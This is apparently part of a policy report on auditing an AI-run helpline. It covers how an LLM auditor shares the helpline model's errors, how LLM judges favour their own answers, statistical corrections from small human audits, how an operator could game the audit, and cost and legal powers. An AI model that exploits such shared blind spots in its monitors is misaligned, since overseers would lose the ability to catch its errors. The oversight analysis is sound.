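
### When the auditor uses the same AI

An overseer with thousands of comments and call transcripts will probably want to use a language model to read them. If the helpline runs on the same model, the review will tend to make the same mistakes as the helpline.

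Suppose the helpline's model misses 10% of complaints, and so does the auditor's. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of complaints escape both. If the auditor's model misses half of the complaints that the helpline's model missed, 5% escape both, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the helpline's count is nearly right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models used as judges also overrated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to compare their own answers with others of equal quality. Many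 models favoured their own, and more capable models were not reliably fairer. Having the judge compare each aspect of an answer separately reduced this bias by 31.5% on average.

Switching to another supplier is still sensible, because a company that sold AI to both the service and its auditor would have a commercial reason to avoid an embarrassing audit and might be able to see what the auditor was asking. But switching doesn't remove the shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same across suppliers and across two kinds of AI judge.

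So people need to read a random sample of all the comments, including those that both models classified as satisfied. This isn't very expensive. Yang and colleagues put the cost of human scoring for their 2,000 responses at $5,000 to $7,500. At that rate, reading one comment from each of the 3,750 people in the three-group survey would cost about $9,000 to $14,000.

### Correcting a large self-run survey with a small audit

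Running a full independent survey every month may be out of the question. A cheaper option is to keep the helpline's data and measure how wrong they are. The method, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), adds a correction from a small trusted sample to an average from a large untrusted one:

corrected estimate = helpline's average for everyone + average of (independent answer − helpline's record) in the audit sample

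Suppose the helpline has recorded each of its 100,000 callers as satisfied or not, using feedback forms where it has them and its own guess from the call where it doesn't. According to these records, 82% are satisfied. The overseer's survey company interviews 800 of the callers, chosen at random, and finds that 66% are satisfied, while the helpline's records show 81% for the same 800. The records overstate satisfaction in this sample by 15 points, so the overseer subtracts 15 points from 82% and gets a corrected estimate of 67%.

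How many fewer interviews the overseer needs depends on how closely the helpline's records match what callers tell the interviewer. As a rule of thumb, Chen and colleagues find that the number of interviews falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number by 36%, from 1,250 to 800, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

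According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026), for the correction to work, the audited people must be representative of everyone else, and the system that produced the records must not have learned from the audit answers. If unhappy callers refuse to talk to the interviewers, the correction will be too small.

A helpline could also game this method. If it had advance access to the list of 800 callers the company would interview, it could keep accurate records for those callers and inflate the rest. The correction would be zero, and the overseer would confirm the inflated 82%. To prevent this, the overseer should take a copy of the records before drawing the sample.

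Many self-run surveys contain no records for people who didn't reply. The overseer could then use the design in *Toward design-based inference for data integration* (2026), which draws the random sample only from people the larger survey missed. If 40% of callers answered the helpline's survey and 82% of them were satisfied, and 55% of a random sample of the others were satisfied, the combined figure is 0.4 × 82 + 0.6 × 55, or about 66%. This design uses every interview efficiently, but it assumes the helpline's 82% is accurate. If politeness or fear had raised that figure by 8 points, the combined figure would be about 3 points too high.

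A reasonable compromise is to run the full three-group survey once, then use smaller audits as long as the correction stays about the same. The oversight body would need to repeat the full survey after a major upgrade to the helpline's model.

### Cost, privacy and legal powers

The three-group survey needs about 14,400 invitations and 3,750 replies. If the overseer paid each respondent $11, Pew's average, the payments would total about $41,000, not counting fieldwork. A ten-minute questionnaire would also take 625 hours of respondents' time, and many of them are ill. People should be able to answer by post, by phone or with a helper, and to refuse without getting another reminder. The overseer could also promise not to ask anyone more than once every two years.

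A list of people who claim a disability benefit is sensitive in itself, and call recordings contain medical details. The overseer should collect only what it needs to contact people and check outcomes, require interviewers and anyone who listens to the recordings to keep what they learn confidential, and set a date for deleting the files.

These checks work only if the operator can't refuse them, so the law, or the contract with a private operator, has to give the overseer access to the caller list, the logs and the outside list. The overseer must also be able to order the operator to keep recordings it would otherwise delete, and to learn of model updates in advance. It needs the right to publish without approval and to demand a public response by a fixed date, because the gap between the crime survey and the police figures was public for about a year before the UK Statistics Authority acted.

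A response may still fall short of what the auditors asked for. TIGTA recommended that the IRS change its rules to require employees to document every dropped or disconnected call. The IRS agreed, then said it would remind employees of the existing procedures. An overseer with the power to repeat its audit could listen to another 200 calls a year later to find out whether the reminder had made a difference.
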